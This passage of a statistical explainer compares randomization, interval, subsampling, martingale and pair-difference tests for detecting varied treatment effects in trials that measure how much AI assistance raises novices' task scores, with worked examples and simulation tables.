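where $\tau$ is the assumed effect. (The preprint by Ding and colleagues has this inequality the wrong way round, which would turn 0.15 into 0.90.)

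This p-value can be trusted because, if everyone really gains 20 points, the filled-in table is correct and would be the same whichever draw had occurred. Each of the 20 draws was equally likely, so the chance of getting one of the three largest ratios was exactly 3 in 20. By the same argument, for any threshold $\alpha$, the p-value is at or below $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds with three people per arm or three thousand, however skewed the scores are.

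The count above includes only ratios that show a larger spread in the AI arm. An analyst who would also have taken a much smaller spread as evidence should add the three ratios at or below 1/7.75, which doubles the p-value to 0.30. With only 20 possible draws, no p-value from this trial could be smaller than 0.05.

Trials of realistic size have too many possible splits to check them all. One hundred people can be split into two arms of 50 in about $10^{29}$ ways, so the analyst draws a few hundred or a few thousand splits at random and calculates the share from those. The redraws should follow the design of the trial. If the researchers randomized separately within each site, the analyst must reshuffle within sites too, as Ding and colleagues did with the Head Start centers.

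### Statistics that respond to shape

The test's validity doesn't depend on using the variance ratio, so an analyst can replace it with any other statistic. Another statistic may be useful because the outcome distributions in two arms can have the same variance but different shapes. Ding and colleagues give the example of a classroom program that helps the lowest-performing students most, where comparing variances may miss the variation in effects.

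Their main alternative compares the whole cumulative distributions. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two arms' cumulative distributions. It is no use here as it stands, because it also grows when everybody gains the same amount. The shifted version first moves the AI arm's scores back by the estimated average effect $\hat\tau$, the difference between the two means:

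$$t_{\mathrm{SKS}} = \max_y \left| \hat F_0(y) - \hat F_1(y + \hat\tau) \right| .$$

The hats on $F_0$ and $F_1$ mean that these are the shares of scores actually observed in each arm.

Take two invented arms of eight. Without AI, four people get stuck at 30 and four reach 50. With AI, one scores 30, six score 50 and one scores 70. The means are 40 and 50, and the variances are identical, so the variance ratio is exactly 1. But after the AI scores move down by 10 points, only one of the eight is at or below 30, compared with four of the eight internet scores. The shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is therefore 3/8. (With eight people per arm this could easily be chance. The point is only that one statistic registers a difference where the other registers none.)

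A quantile is the score below which a given share of people fall; the median is the 50% quantile. If AI shifted the whole distribution by a constant, the gap between the arms would be the same at every quantile. Ding and colleagues therefore also consider a statistic from the economists Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, which in one form is

$$t_{\mathrm{Q}} = \max_q \left| \hat\tau(q) - \hat\tau \right| ,$$

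where $\hat\tau(q)$ is the difference between the arms at quantile $q$. In the trial of eight per arm, lining up the scores from lowest to highest gives differences of 0, 20, 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 and 20. Their mean is 10 and none is more than 10 points away from it, so the statistic is 10 points. The differences are individual gains only if AI leaves everyone's rank unchanged.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is a share of people, so someone who scores far above everyone else counts no more than someone who scores just above them. The quantile gap is in points, so it grows with the size of a gain at the top, which also makes it more sensitive to a single extreme score.

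Here is what all three give for the six-person trial, still assuming an effect of 20.

| Statistic | Observed value | Draws at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio, larger in the AI arm | 7.75 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |
| Quantile statistic | 20 points | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| Shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

The last p-value is 1 because a gap of 1/3 is the smallest possible between two arms of three people, unless their shifted scores coincide exactly. The one score of 100 dominates the variance but barely affects a statistic that counts people. Each of the three p-values is valid if the analyst chose that statistic beforehand. Computing all three and reporting the smallest would make the test invalid.

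Comparing whole distributions doesn't help either in the earlier case, where only the five weakest of a hundred novices gain, by 40 points each. If unaided scores are bell-shaped, the true gap between the shifted distributions is only about 0.03. In a trial with 50 people per arm, chance alone would usually produce a much larger gap.

### Why an estimated effect breaks the standard test

So far the analyst has known the average effect. If that were ever true, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison would not even need a randomization test. After a shift by the true effect, the two arms are samples from the same distribution, and for continuous scores the size of the largest gap then depends only on how the two arms' scores interleave. Statisticians have a standard table for it, which works for any shape of distribution. In large trials, the 5% cutoff is about

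$$1.36 \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}} .$$

In practice the analyst has to estimate the average effect from the same scores. The average effect is a nuisance parameter, because the test depends on it although the question is whether the effect varies. Using the estimate in place of the true effect and then consulting the standard table gives wrong p-values at any sample size, even though the estimate gets better as the trial grows.

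A supplement to the paper by Ding and colleagues works out why. With $f_0$ for the density of the unaided scores (how tightly they crowd around a given value), a constant effect implies that in a large trial

$$\hat F_1(y+\hat\tau) - \hat F_0(y) \;\approx\; \left\{\hat F_1(y+\tau) - \hat F_0(y)\right\} + f_0(y)\,(\hat\tau - \tau) .$$

The part in braces is the gap that the standard table describes. The second part comes from misaligning the arms by $\hat\tau - \tau$. As the trial grows, both parts shrink at the same rate, so the second never becomes negligible relative to the first. Its size depends on the unknown $f_0$, and the standard table does not account for this part.

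Whether this causes too many rejections or too few depends on the shape of the scores. For bell-shaped scores, the gap at the median has a standard deviation of 0.50 if the true effect is known and 0.30 if the analyst estimates it, in units of $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, the same units as the cutoff of 1.36. The second number is smaller because the two parts partly cancel. When the AI arm happens to draw too many strong participants, its scores lie too far to the right, but the estimated effect is also too large, so subtracting it from the scores undoes much of the error. The observed gap is therefore smaller than the table allows for, and the test almost never rejects.

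Exponential scores, by contrast, cluster near a lower limit and thin out in a long upper tail, as scores might if most novices made almost no progress and a few made a lot. The few high scores make the estimated effect noisy, and with so many scores near the lower limit, even a slight misalignment makes one arm start visibly lower than the other. At that limit, the misalignment part alone has a standard deviation of 1 in these units. A normally distributed quantity with that standard deviation is above 1.36 or below -1.36 about 17% of the time, so in large trials the test must reject a true hypothesis at least about that often, instead of 5% of the time.

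Durbin (1973) analyzed the general version of this difficulty in *Weak Convergence of the Sample Distribution Function when Parameters are Estimated*, and econometricians call it the Durbin problem. Reshuffling does not automatically remove it. Chung and Olivares (2020) prove in *Permutation Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with a Nuisance Parameter* that a permutation test that plugs in the estimated effect can have the wrong error rate even in very large samples, because the reshuffled gaps are distributed as if the effect were known and the real gap is not.

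Ding and colleagues avoid part of this trouble by recomputing everything in each redrawn trial, including the estimated effect, so the reference distribution includes the extra noise. The simplest form of their test, the plug-in randomization test, fills in the missing scores with $\hat\tau$ and then proceeds as in the six-person example. But the filled-in table is wrong whenever $\hat\tau$ is wrong. With exponential scores, a wrong shift blurs the sharp lower edge of the distribution. The redrawn trials then probably have smaller gaps than they should, which makes the real gap look more unusual than it is.

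### The largest p-value over an interval

Ding and colleagues adopt a remedy from a 1994 paper by the statisticians Berger and Boos. Because the true effect is unknown, they compute the p-value for every plausible value of the effect and report the largest.

In the six-person trial, the assumed effect can matter a lot. It changes the filled-in scores, and therefore the number of draws that reach the observed variance ratio, which is 7.75 under any assumption.

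| Assumed effect | Draws with a ratio of at least 7.75 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |
| −7 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |
| 38 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |

The estimated effect is 20 points with a standard error of 17, so all of these values are plausible. An analyst allowed to choose among them could report any p-value from 0.05 to 0.35, but the test requires reporting the largest.

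Searching over every conceivable effect, from minus infinity to infinity, would give a valid p-value, but no computer could finish the search, and some absurd effect might produce a large p-value and hide real variation. Ding and colleagues therefore search only a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it misses the true effect with probability at most some small $\gamma$. They then add $\gamma$ to the result to pay for those misses:

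$$p_\gamma = \max_{\tau' \in \mathrm{CI}_\gamma} p(\tau') + \gamma .$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval from about −36 to 76 points for the six-person trial, though the formula is only a rough guide with three people per arm. The largest p-value for any assumed effect in that interval is 0.35, which occurs for effects between about −8 and −5. Adding $\gamma$ gives $p_\gamma = 0.351$.

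To prove that $p_\gamma$ is valid, let $\tau_0$ be the true constant effect, and suppose the analyst rejects when $p_\gamma \le \alpha$. A false rejection can happen in two ways.

- The interval misses $\tau_0$. This has probability at most $\gamma$.
- The interval contains $\tau_0$, and the maximum over the interval is still no larger than $\alpha - \gamma$. Then $p(\tau_0)$, being one of the p-values in the search, is also no larger than $\alpha - \gamma$. But $p(\tau_0)$ comes from a randomization test with the correct effect, so this has probability at most $\alpha - \gamma$.

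Adding the two gives

$$\Pr(p_\gamma \le \alpha) \;\le\; \gamma + (\alpha - \gamma) = \alpha .$$

The proof requires a confidence interval that misses the true average effect at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the time. Analysts can build an exact one by running randomization tests on the average effect, but in practice Ding and colleagues use the usual approximate interval based on Neyman's standard error, so the guarantee for small trials is also approximate.

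They illustrate the method with one simulated trial of 200 people, half in each arm, with exponential scores and a constant effect of 2. With the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the p-value is 0.16 if they use the true effect. It falls to 0.09 if they use the estimated effect, which overstates the evidence against a constant effect. The maximum p-value over a 99.9% confidence interval for the effect is 0.17.

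The maximum is so close to the correct answer because the p-value peaks when the assumed effect is near the true effect. Ding and colleagues report that this pattern is typical of the statistic, and that p-values for effects moderately far from the truth usually fall toward zero or stay flat, but they have no proof that this always happens. If p-values rose toward the ends of the interval instead, the test would stay valid but lose power.

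### How often each version rejects a true hypothesis

Ding and colleagues then simulated 5,000 trials for each combination of method, distribution and sample size. The treatment effect was exactly 1 unit for everyone, so every rejection was false, and an acceptable test rejects in at most about 5% of trials. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each version of the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected. The $t_5$ distribution is symmetric like the normal, but extreme scores are more common in it.

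| Scores | Sample size | Estimated effect, standard table | Plug-in randomization | Maximum over a 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| $t_5$ | 100 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| $t_5$ | 1,000 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Exponential | 100 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 36.2 | 15.1 | 4.5 |
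| Log-normal | 1,000 | 44.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

As the formula predicts, the test with the standard table never rejects when the scores are symmetric and rejects far too often when they are skewed. Larger samples make the over-rejection worse. The 21.4% rejection rate for exponential scores is consistent with the rough minimum of 17%. That minimum counts only the misalignment at the lower limit, and the largest gap is sometimes elsewhere.

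Plug-in randomization works for symmetric scores. For skewed scores, it improves as the sample grows and the estimated effect becomes more precise, but with 100 people it still rejects a true hypothesis two to three times as often as it should. This problem matters for uplift trials, because many have 100 people or fewer and novices' scores on hard tasks are often bunched near the bottom.

The interval method's false positive rate stays at or below 5% throughout, but it is only 1.9% for normal scores at a sample size of 100. A test this conservative loses some power. Chung and Olivares criticize it for being conservative and propose a different correction. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) also takes the largest p-value over plausible effects, combines this with machine learning, and finds that power remains competitive with popular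 alternatives in its simulations.

### Which hypothesis the test rejects

The proof above assumes that everyone gains the same amount. If gains differed, the filled-in scores would be wrong even with the correct average effect. The statistics, however, respond only to departures from a constant shift. *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes* (2026) points out this mismatch. Ding and colleagues treat a test of one hypothesis as a test of the other, admit that this is not formally correct, and mention unpublished simulations in which the resulting tests were valid and somewhat cautious.

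The mismatch could matter in an uplift trial, because chance events such as random contamination can make the constant-effect hypothesis false while leaving the two distributions the same. One might worry that the test would then reject too often for a reason of no practical interest.

A result in Chung and Olivares's paper implies that random contamination would not cause extra false rejections, provided the participants resemble independent draws from some larger population. Suppose the two arms' score distributions differ by a known constant shift. Once the analyst subtracts the shift from the AI arm's scores, all the scores are draws from a single distribution, so every way of dividing them between the arms was equally likely. The test is then exact for the constant-shift hypothesis, whatever the individual effects are. The two-step proof for the interval method also applies, given a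 valid interval for the shift. Independence is doubtful if, for example, participants share a bench or swap advice.

### The hettx package

The R package hettx, documented in *Fisherian and Neymanian Methods for Detecting and Measuring Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and colleagues, 2026), implements the test. Its function `detect_idiosyncratic()` uses the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic unless the user supplies another. By default it tries 151 assumed effects, spaced more closely near the estimate, and redraws the assignment 500 times for each. The default $\gamma$ is 0.0001, which is smaller than the 0.001 in the paper's simulations and gives a wider interval.

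By default, the function reshuffles treatment assignments freely across all participants, so a user whose trial randomized within sites or pairs has to supply a function that redraws assignments the same way. With the default 500 redraws, a p-value of 0.05 for a single assumed effect has a standard error of about 0.01. Taking the largest of 151 noisy p-values tends to push the result upward, which is the safer direction, but more redraws take little compute and are worth running when a result is close to the threshold.

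Bertling, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *detect_idiosyncratic() Tutorial*, run the function on 500 simulated people whose effects vary. The maximized p-value is 0.20 and the plug-in p-value is 0.05. To save time, they use only 20 redraws for each of 11 assumed effects, and the package's range for the noise in the maximized p-value is 0.001 to 0.44. Some later examples in the tutorial print a p-value of 0.0001, also from 20 redraws. This means only that none of the 20 reached the observed statistic, so the package added $\gamma$ to a share of zero. Chung and Olivares count the actual assignment as one of the draws, which would keep the p-value from falling below 1/21, or about 0.05.

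The package also offers the kurtosis-corrected variance test, which involves no reshuffling. On the same 500 people, the variance ratio is 1.57 and the one-sided p-value is 0.0005 (two-sided, 0.001). The simulated effects tend to be larger for people with higher unaided scores, the pattern that inflates the treated variance most. The variance test, which is aimed at that pattern, gave strong evidence of effect variation in data where the general-purpose comparison of distributions gave little, at least with so few redraws.

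## Are there better ways to handle the unknown average effect?

The interval method of Ding and colleagues takes the largest p-value over a range of plausible average effects, so its p-value is almost always at least as large as it would be if the true average effect were known. Chung and Olivares object that this makes the test too cautious. They simulated trials in which everyone gained the same amount and counted how often each test wrongly rejected a constant effect at the 5% level. The table shows these rejections as percentages of 5,000 trials. Sample sizes are totals for both arms (80 people means 50 controls and 30 treated).

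| Scores | People | Effect known | Interval method | Subsampling | Martingale test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal | 50 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Normal | 80 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| $t_5$ | 13 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $t_5$ | 50 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| $t_5$ | 80 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Log-normal | 13 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Log-normal | 50 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
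| Log-normal | 80 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

When the average effect is known, the false positive rate is close to 5% even in a trial of 13, so small samples alone do not explain why the test is conservative. It is partly conservative because $\gamma$ is set to 0.01, which means the largest p-value must be 0.04 or less to reject at the 5% level. The default in hettx is $\gamma = 0.0001$.

Such caution usually reduces power. In *Testing for Idiosyncratic Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Ramirez-Cuellar (2023) simulated trials of 100 people in which gains rose in proportion to the scores people would have had without treatment, so that the treated arm's SD was 1.5 times the control arm's. With normal scores, the interval method with the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic detected the variation in 18.5% of trials. The same statistic would have detected it in 38.0% with a cutoff tuned to reject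 exactly 5% of true hypotheses, though analysts could not use that cutoff in practice because finding it requires knowing the distribution of the scores. The caution therefore roughly halved the power with normal scores. It did not reduce power with log-normal scores, where the detection rate was 17.6% with the interval method and 14.0% with the tuned cutoff.

### Subsampling

The economists Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val published a test in 2005 that estimates the noise in the statistic from small subsets of the trial. Let $D(q)$ be the difference between the arms at quantile $q$, minus the estimated average effect. The test statistic is $\sqrt{N}\max_q |D(q)|$. The analyst then draws many subsets of $b$ participants, recomputes the differences $D_b(q)$ in each, and calculates

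$$\sqrt{b}\,\max_q |D_b(q) - D(q)| .$$

Subtracting $D(q)$ removes any variation the full trial shows, so the subsets behave like a trial with a constant effect. The test rejects a constant effect if the full trial's statistic exceeds 95% of the subset values. Each subset has its own estimate of the average effect, so these values include the noise from estimating it.

The test has the right error rate in the limit, as the subsets become large while remaining a small fraction of the trial. Chernozhukov (2002), in *Inference on quantile regression process*, stresses that resampling has the practical advantage of not requiring the analyst to estimate the density of the scores. But an uplift trial is too small to fit this theory well. Chung and Olivares set $b = 20 + N^{1/4}$, which gives subsets of about 23 people in a trial of 50. In a trial of 13, the formula gives subsets of 22, which is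 larger than the trial itself, so the subsampling figures for that size mean little.

The power of subsampling depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. In Ramirez-Cuellar's trials of 100 people, subsampling detected the variation 39.4% of the time with normal scores, about twice as often as the interval method. With log-normal scores, it detected the variation 5.7% of the time, a third of the interval method's rate.

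### The martingale transformation

Chung and Olivares instead remove the error that comes from estimating the average effect. That error adds about $f_0(y)(\hat\tau - \tau)$ to the gap between the shifted distributions. The size of this term is unknown, but it always has the shape of the density $f_0$, so a regression can remove it, much as an analyst removes a trend from a time series. The calculation adapts a 1981 method by the statistician Estate Khmaladze.

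1. Move from the lowest score to the highest in small steps that each cover the same share of the distribution, and record how much the gap changes at each step.
2. At every step, regress the changes from that point to the top on a constant and on the slope of $\log f_0$.
3. Subtract the regression's prediction for that step, add up the remainders, and take the largest absolute value of the running total.

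The misalignment adds an exact multiple of the slope variable to the changes, so the regression removes all of it from the remainders. In a large trial with a constant shift, the running total then behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, whatever the distribution of the scores. Brownian motion is a martingale, meaning its expected next change is always zero. Chung and Olivares then get the cutoff by reshuffling the shifted scores between the arms.

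The error rate provably approaches 5% as the trial grows, provided that the scores are continuous with a smooth density and the trial used simple randomization. The analyst also has to estimate $f_0$ and its slope from the data, which is difficult with only 50 scores. Even so, the false-rejection rates in the table above are never far above 5%.

The next table gives their power results for log-normal scores, in percent.

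| People | SD ratio 1.2: martingale | Interval | Subsampling | SD ratio 1.5: martingale | Interval | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 23.2 | 15.3 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 29.1 | 18.8 | 3.4 | 85.2 | 66.2 | 31.4 |
| 800 | 61.1 | 35.2 | 8.1 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 71.7 |

The sample sizes in the original table could be per arm or in total. They are almost certainly totals, because Ramirez-Cuellar, who reports totals, has nearly the same figures for the interval method and subsampling from 100 people up. In the row for 50 people, those two tests seem to detect small variation more often than large variation. Chung and Olivares probably printed these entries in the wrong columns, since swapping them gives figures close to Ramirez-Cuellar's.

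The two papers disagree about the martingale test. Ramirez-Cuellar finds it "overly conservative". With log-normal scores and an SD ratio of 1.5, it detected the variation in 1.5% of his trials of 100 people and in none of his trials of 1,000. With a tuned cutoff, the same statistic detected it in 34.3% and 99.7% of trials respectively, the best results of any statistic he tried on log-normal scores. Chung and Olivares prove that the reshuffled cutoff settles at a fixed value even when effects vary, so power should not vanish as the trial grows. This suggests that something went wrong with the cutoffs in his runs and that the statistic is sound for log-normal scores.

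Exponential scores, which may resemble novices' scores on a hard task, are a more serious problem. Their density jumps at the lower limit, which violates the smoothness assumption, and Chung and Olivares did not simulate them. In Ramirez-Cuellar's trials of 100 people, the martingale statistic detected the variation 14.8% of the time, even with a tuned cutoff, while the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic detected it 41.7% of the time.

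Chung and Olivares (2025), in *Quantile‐Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, apply the same transformation to differences between quantiles. An analyst can then see where in the distribution the arms differ, in points on the outcome scale, and fast algorithms for quantile regression reduce computing time. The test still requires large samples and a smooth, positive density over the quantiles it uses. In simulations in the 2023 working version, it rejected a true hypothesis 4.6% to 4.9% of the time with 100 people. With normal scores and an SD ratio of 1.5, it detected the variation in 48% of trials of that size, compared with 30% for subsampling. They did not run the interval method, but Ramirez-Cuellar's 18.5% for that method in the same setting suggests that the quantile test has a large advantage.

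When they tested data from a Connecticut welfare reform that had randomized nearly 5,000 families, they used only people with positive earnings, partly because a cluster at zero could violate the density assumption. Doing the same in an uplift trial would mean dropping everyone who scored zero. If AI helps some people score above zero who otherwise wouldn't, the remaining participants in the two arms are no longer comparable.

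### Comparing people within the same arm

Ramirez-Cuellar's test uses differences between pairs of people in the same arm. If AI adds $\tau$ to everyone's score, it drops out of every such difference:

$$Y_i(1) - Y_j(1) = \{Y_i(0) + \tau\} - \{Y_j(0) + \tau\} = Y_i(0) - Y_j(0) .$$

Under a constant shift, then, the differences within the AI arm have the same distribution as those within the internet arm, and the analyst never needs to know $\tau$. The test statistic is

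$$L = \frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i,j\,\in\,\text{AI}} e^{-(Y_i - Y_j)^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_{i,j\,\in\,\text{internet}} e^{-(Y_i - Y_j)^2} .$$

Each pair's contribution to the sum falls from nearly 1 when the two scores are similar to nearly 0 when they are very different. The earlier trial of six had AI scores of 45, 65 and 100 and internet scores of 40, 50 and 60. With scores measured in units of 20 points, the average contribution is 0.43 in the AI arm and 0.76 in the internet arm, so $L$ is −0.34. It is negative because the AI scores are farther apart.

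Ramirez-Cuellar derives $L$ from the characteristic function, $\varphi(t) = \mathrm{E}[e^{\mathrm{i}tY}]$, which determines a distribution. Shifting the scores by $\tau$ multiplies this function by $e^{\mathrm{i}\tau t}$, a complex number of length 1, so $|\varphi(t)|^2$ does not change. $L$ is the difference between the arms in $|\varphi(t)|^2$, averaged over $t$ with bell-curve weights.

$L$ depends heavily on the unit of measurement. On a 100-point scale, two people 5 points apart would contribute $e^{-25}$, which is practically zero, so little besides tied scores would count toward $L$. An analyst should therefore first divide all scores by a common number, chosen in advance, that is close to their likely SD.

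Pair differences also cannot distinguish a distribution from its mirror image. Suppose that without AI, three quarters of novices score 30 and the rest score 50, and that with AI, one quarter score 30 and the rest score 50. No constant shift turns one distribution into the other, but pair differences have the same distribution in both arms, so $L$ is zero apart from chance. The shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 1/2.

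The theory assumes a large random sample from some population but, unlike the martingale test, does not require continuous scores. Ramirez-Cuellar tried two ways of finding the cutoff. The bootstrap redraws participants with replacement and avoids estimating the average effect. Reshuffling estimates the average effect and uses it to fill in the missing scores. With exponential scores and 50 people, the bootstrap rejected a true hypothesis 10.4% of the time and reshuffling 7.1%. He concludes that avoiding the estimate brings "zero or at most modest gains" in small samples, probably because the difference in means is already a good estimate and resampling reproduces most of its noise.

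To control false rejections in small trials, he returned to the interval method and took the largest p-value over 21 assumed average effects. This lowered the false rejection rate to 4.3% or less in every setting. The next table compares the power (in percent) of this version with that of subsampling and the interval method based on the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for an SD ratio of 1.5 and equal-sized arms.

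| Scores | People | Pair differences, interval | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, interval | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 25.6 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Normal | 100 | 60.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |
| $t_5$ | 50 | 22.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| $t_5$ | 100 | 48.8 | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| Exponential | 50 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Exponential | 100 | 33.5 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Log-normal | 50 | 12.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 26.5 | 17.6 | 5.7 |

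Pair differences do best in every row, and by a wide margin with symmetric scores. Both interval columns take the largest p-value, so the improvement must come from the statistic. Much of the interval method's apparent weakness is therefore due to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which performs poorly in small samples. However, the simulation favors a statistic that responds to spread, because the gains rise in proportion to unaided scores and so stretch the treated distribution.

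On real data the tests can disagree widely. Ramirez-Cuellar applied them to 40 outcomes from a microcredit experiment with 1,196 loan applicants in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The interval method with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic rejected a constant treatment effect for 3 outcomes, the bootstrapped pair test for 13, subsampling for 16 and the reshuffled pair test for 22. Nobody knows how many of the outcomes had effects that truly varied. Many of the outcomes were also yes-or-no answers or counts, which the theory of several of these tests does not cover.

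### The case for the interval method

The interval method's guarantee holds at any sample size if the confidence interval for the average effect is exact, whereas the guarantees for the alternatives hold only in the limit of large samples. Simulations can show that an alternative behaves well with 50 normal or log-normal scores, but the scores in a real trial may follow a distribution that nobody has simulated.

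Ding and colleagues also point out that the physical randomization justifies their test, so participants need not be a random sample from any population. Volunteers in an uplift trial rarely are. The test can also accommodate randomization within sites or pairs, whereas Chung and Olivares's theory covers only simple randomization, and Ramirez-Cuellar's assumes independent random sampling.

### Choosing a test

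For a trial with fewer than about 200 people, or one randomized within sites, the interval method is the safest choice. Pair differences are a good default statistic if AI is likely to spread the scores out. If the scores are close to normal, comparing SDs directly is even better. The standard error formula for the log SD ratio implies about 81% power in the setting where pair differences reached 60.9%. The shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic suits trials where AI might change the shape of the distribution without changing its spread, or larger trials with many scores near the bottom.

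The martingale tests are attractive when a trial has several hundred participants, simple randomization and smooth, continuous scores, especially scores with a long upper tail. With tied scores and at least 200 people, the bootstrapped pair test is a reasonable choice. Subsampling is hard to recommend, because pair differences with the interval method had at least as much power in all of Ramirez-Cuellar's settings. Two newer tests, *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) and *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026), are useful for testing whether the average effect differs between people with different recorded characteristics, which is a different question.

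## Can baseline measurements sharpen the test or explain the variation?

The tests described so far require only the final scores and each participant's arm. Most trials also collect baseline data before treatment begins, such as participants' training or their scores on an earlier test. Analysts can use these data to remove predictable differences between people, which makes variation in treatment effects easier to detect. They can also test whether treatment effects vary more than a stated model explains, such as one with separate effects for people with and without biology training.

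### Removing predictable differences

Novices' scores would differ widely even if nobody had AI, and these differences can drown out any variation in the gains. Ding and colleagues reduce the problem by running their randomization test on residuals. The analyst regresses the scores on the treatment arm and the baseline measures, using the same slope for each measure in both arms. A participant's residual $\hat e_i$ is the score minus the regression's prediction. The regression-adjusted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two arms' distributions of residuals:

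$$t_{\mathrm{RKS}} = \max_y \left| \hat F_{e1}(y) - \hat F_{e0}(y) \right| .$$

Without baseline measures, the prediction is the arm's mean, and the statistic equals the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The variance ratio can also be computed from residuals.

Suppose the unaided scores have an SD of 10, and the gains have an SD of 5 and are unrelated to anything else. The gains add 25 to the variance in the AI arm however well the baseline data predict the scores. Better prediction leaves less of the other variance unexplained, so the 25 makes up a larger share of what remains. The last column gives the approximate power of the log SD ratio test with 50 people per arm and bell-shaped scores.

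| Share of unaided variance predicted | Residual variance, internet arm | Residual variance, AI arm | Variance ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 12% |
| 9% | 91 | 116 | 1.27 | 14% |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 1.50 | 29% |
| 74% | 26 | 51 | 1.96 | 65% |

*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* reports a simulation modeled on the Head Start trial in which three background variables predicted 9% of the variance. Adding one variable that resembled a pre-test raised this to 74%.

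The test is valid even if the regression is wrong. The baseline measures stay the same in every redraw, and the analyst reruns the regression and recomputes the gap each time. The regression is therefore only a step in calculating the statistic, and randomization guarantees the error rate for any statistic chosen in advance. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship reduces power but does not increase false rejections.

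This argument requires baseline measures that the treatment could not have changed. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys in the fifth of 39 laboratory sessions, after randomization. By then, participants in the LLM arm had already had access to the models for several sessions, which could have affected how they described their experience with AI.

Ding and colleagues expect adjusting for baseline measurements to increase power in general, but it can also hide treatment effect variation. Suppose a pre-test has an SD of 10, and each extra point on it is associated with 0.8 more points on the task without AI and 1.2 more with AI. The pre-test leaves a variance of 36 unexplained in both arms, so the raw variances are 100 and 180, a ratio of 1.8. If the arms are of equal size, a regression with a common slope estimates that slope as 1.0, which is 0.2 too high for the arm without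 AI and 0.2 too low for the arm with it. The residual variance is then 36 + 0.2² × 100 = 40 in both arms, and the ratio is 1. Something similar may have happened in the depression trial, where the difference in variance shrank after adjustment for starting severity.

Adjustment can also reveal variation that is not visible in the raw scores. Suppose instead that AI halves the advantage from each additional pre-test point, from 0.8 to 0.4 points, but makes outcomes vary more among people with the same pre-test score, raising the unexplained variance from 36 to 84. The raw variance is 100 in both arms. After adjustment with a common slope of 0.6, the residual variances are 40 and 88, a ratio of 2.2. It is therefore worth planning both an adjusted and an unadjusted test, with a correction for running two.

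### Testing for variation beyond a model

Finding that gains vary is not very informative if everyone already expected AI to help untrained people more. The more useful hypothesis may be that training accounts for all of the variation:

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_i \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ for some } \beta_0 \text{ and } \beta_1 ,$$

where $B_i$ is 1 for people with biology training and 0 for everyone else. The effect is $\beta_0$ for untrained people and $\beta_0 + \beta_1$ for trained people. The constant-effect hypothesis is the special case $\beta_1 = 0$, and a richer model adds a term for each further trait.

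The analyst can again fill in every missing score by assuming a value for each effect. If the assumed effect is 20 points without training and 5 points with it, an AI-arm score of 60 implies an unaided score of 40 for an untrained person and 55 for a trained one. The regression now includes an interaction that lets the effect of AI depend on training. With two training groups, each residual is a person's score minus the mean for people with the same training in the same arm. The test then compares the two arms' residuals.

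With two nuisance parameters now, the analyst searches a two-dimensional confidence region for the largest p-value and adds $\gamma$ as before. The earlier proof still works because the region misses the true pair of effects with probability at most $\gamma$. But the computation grows quickly. Trying 151 values for each effect means testing 22,801 pairs, and a third effect would raise this to about 3.4 million combinations, each requiring hundreds of redraws.

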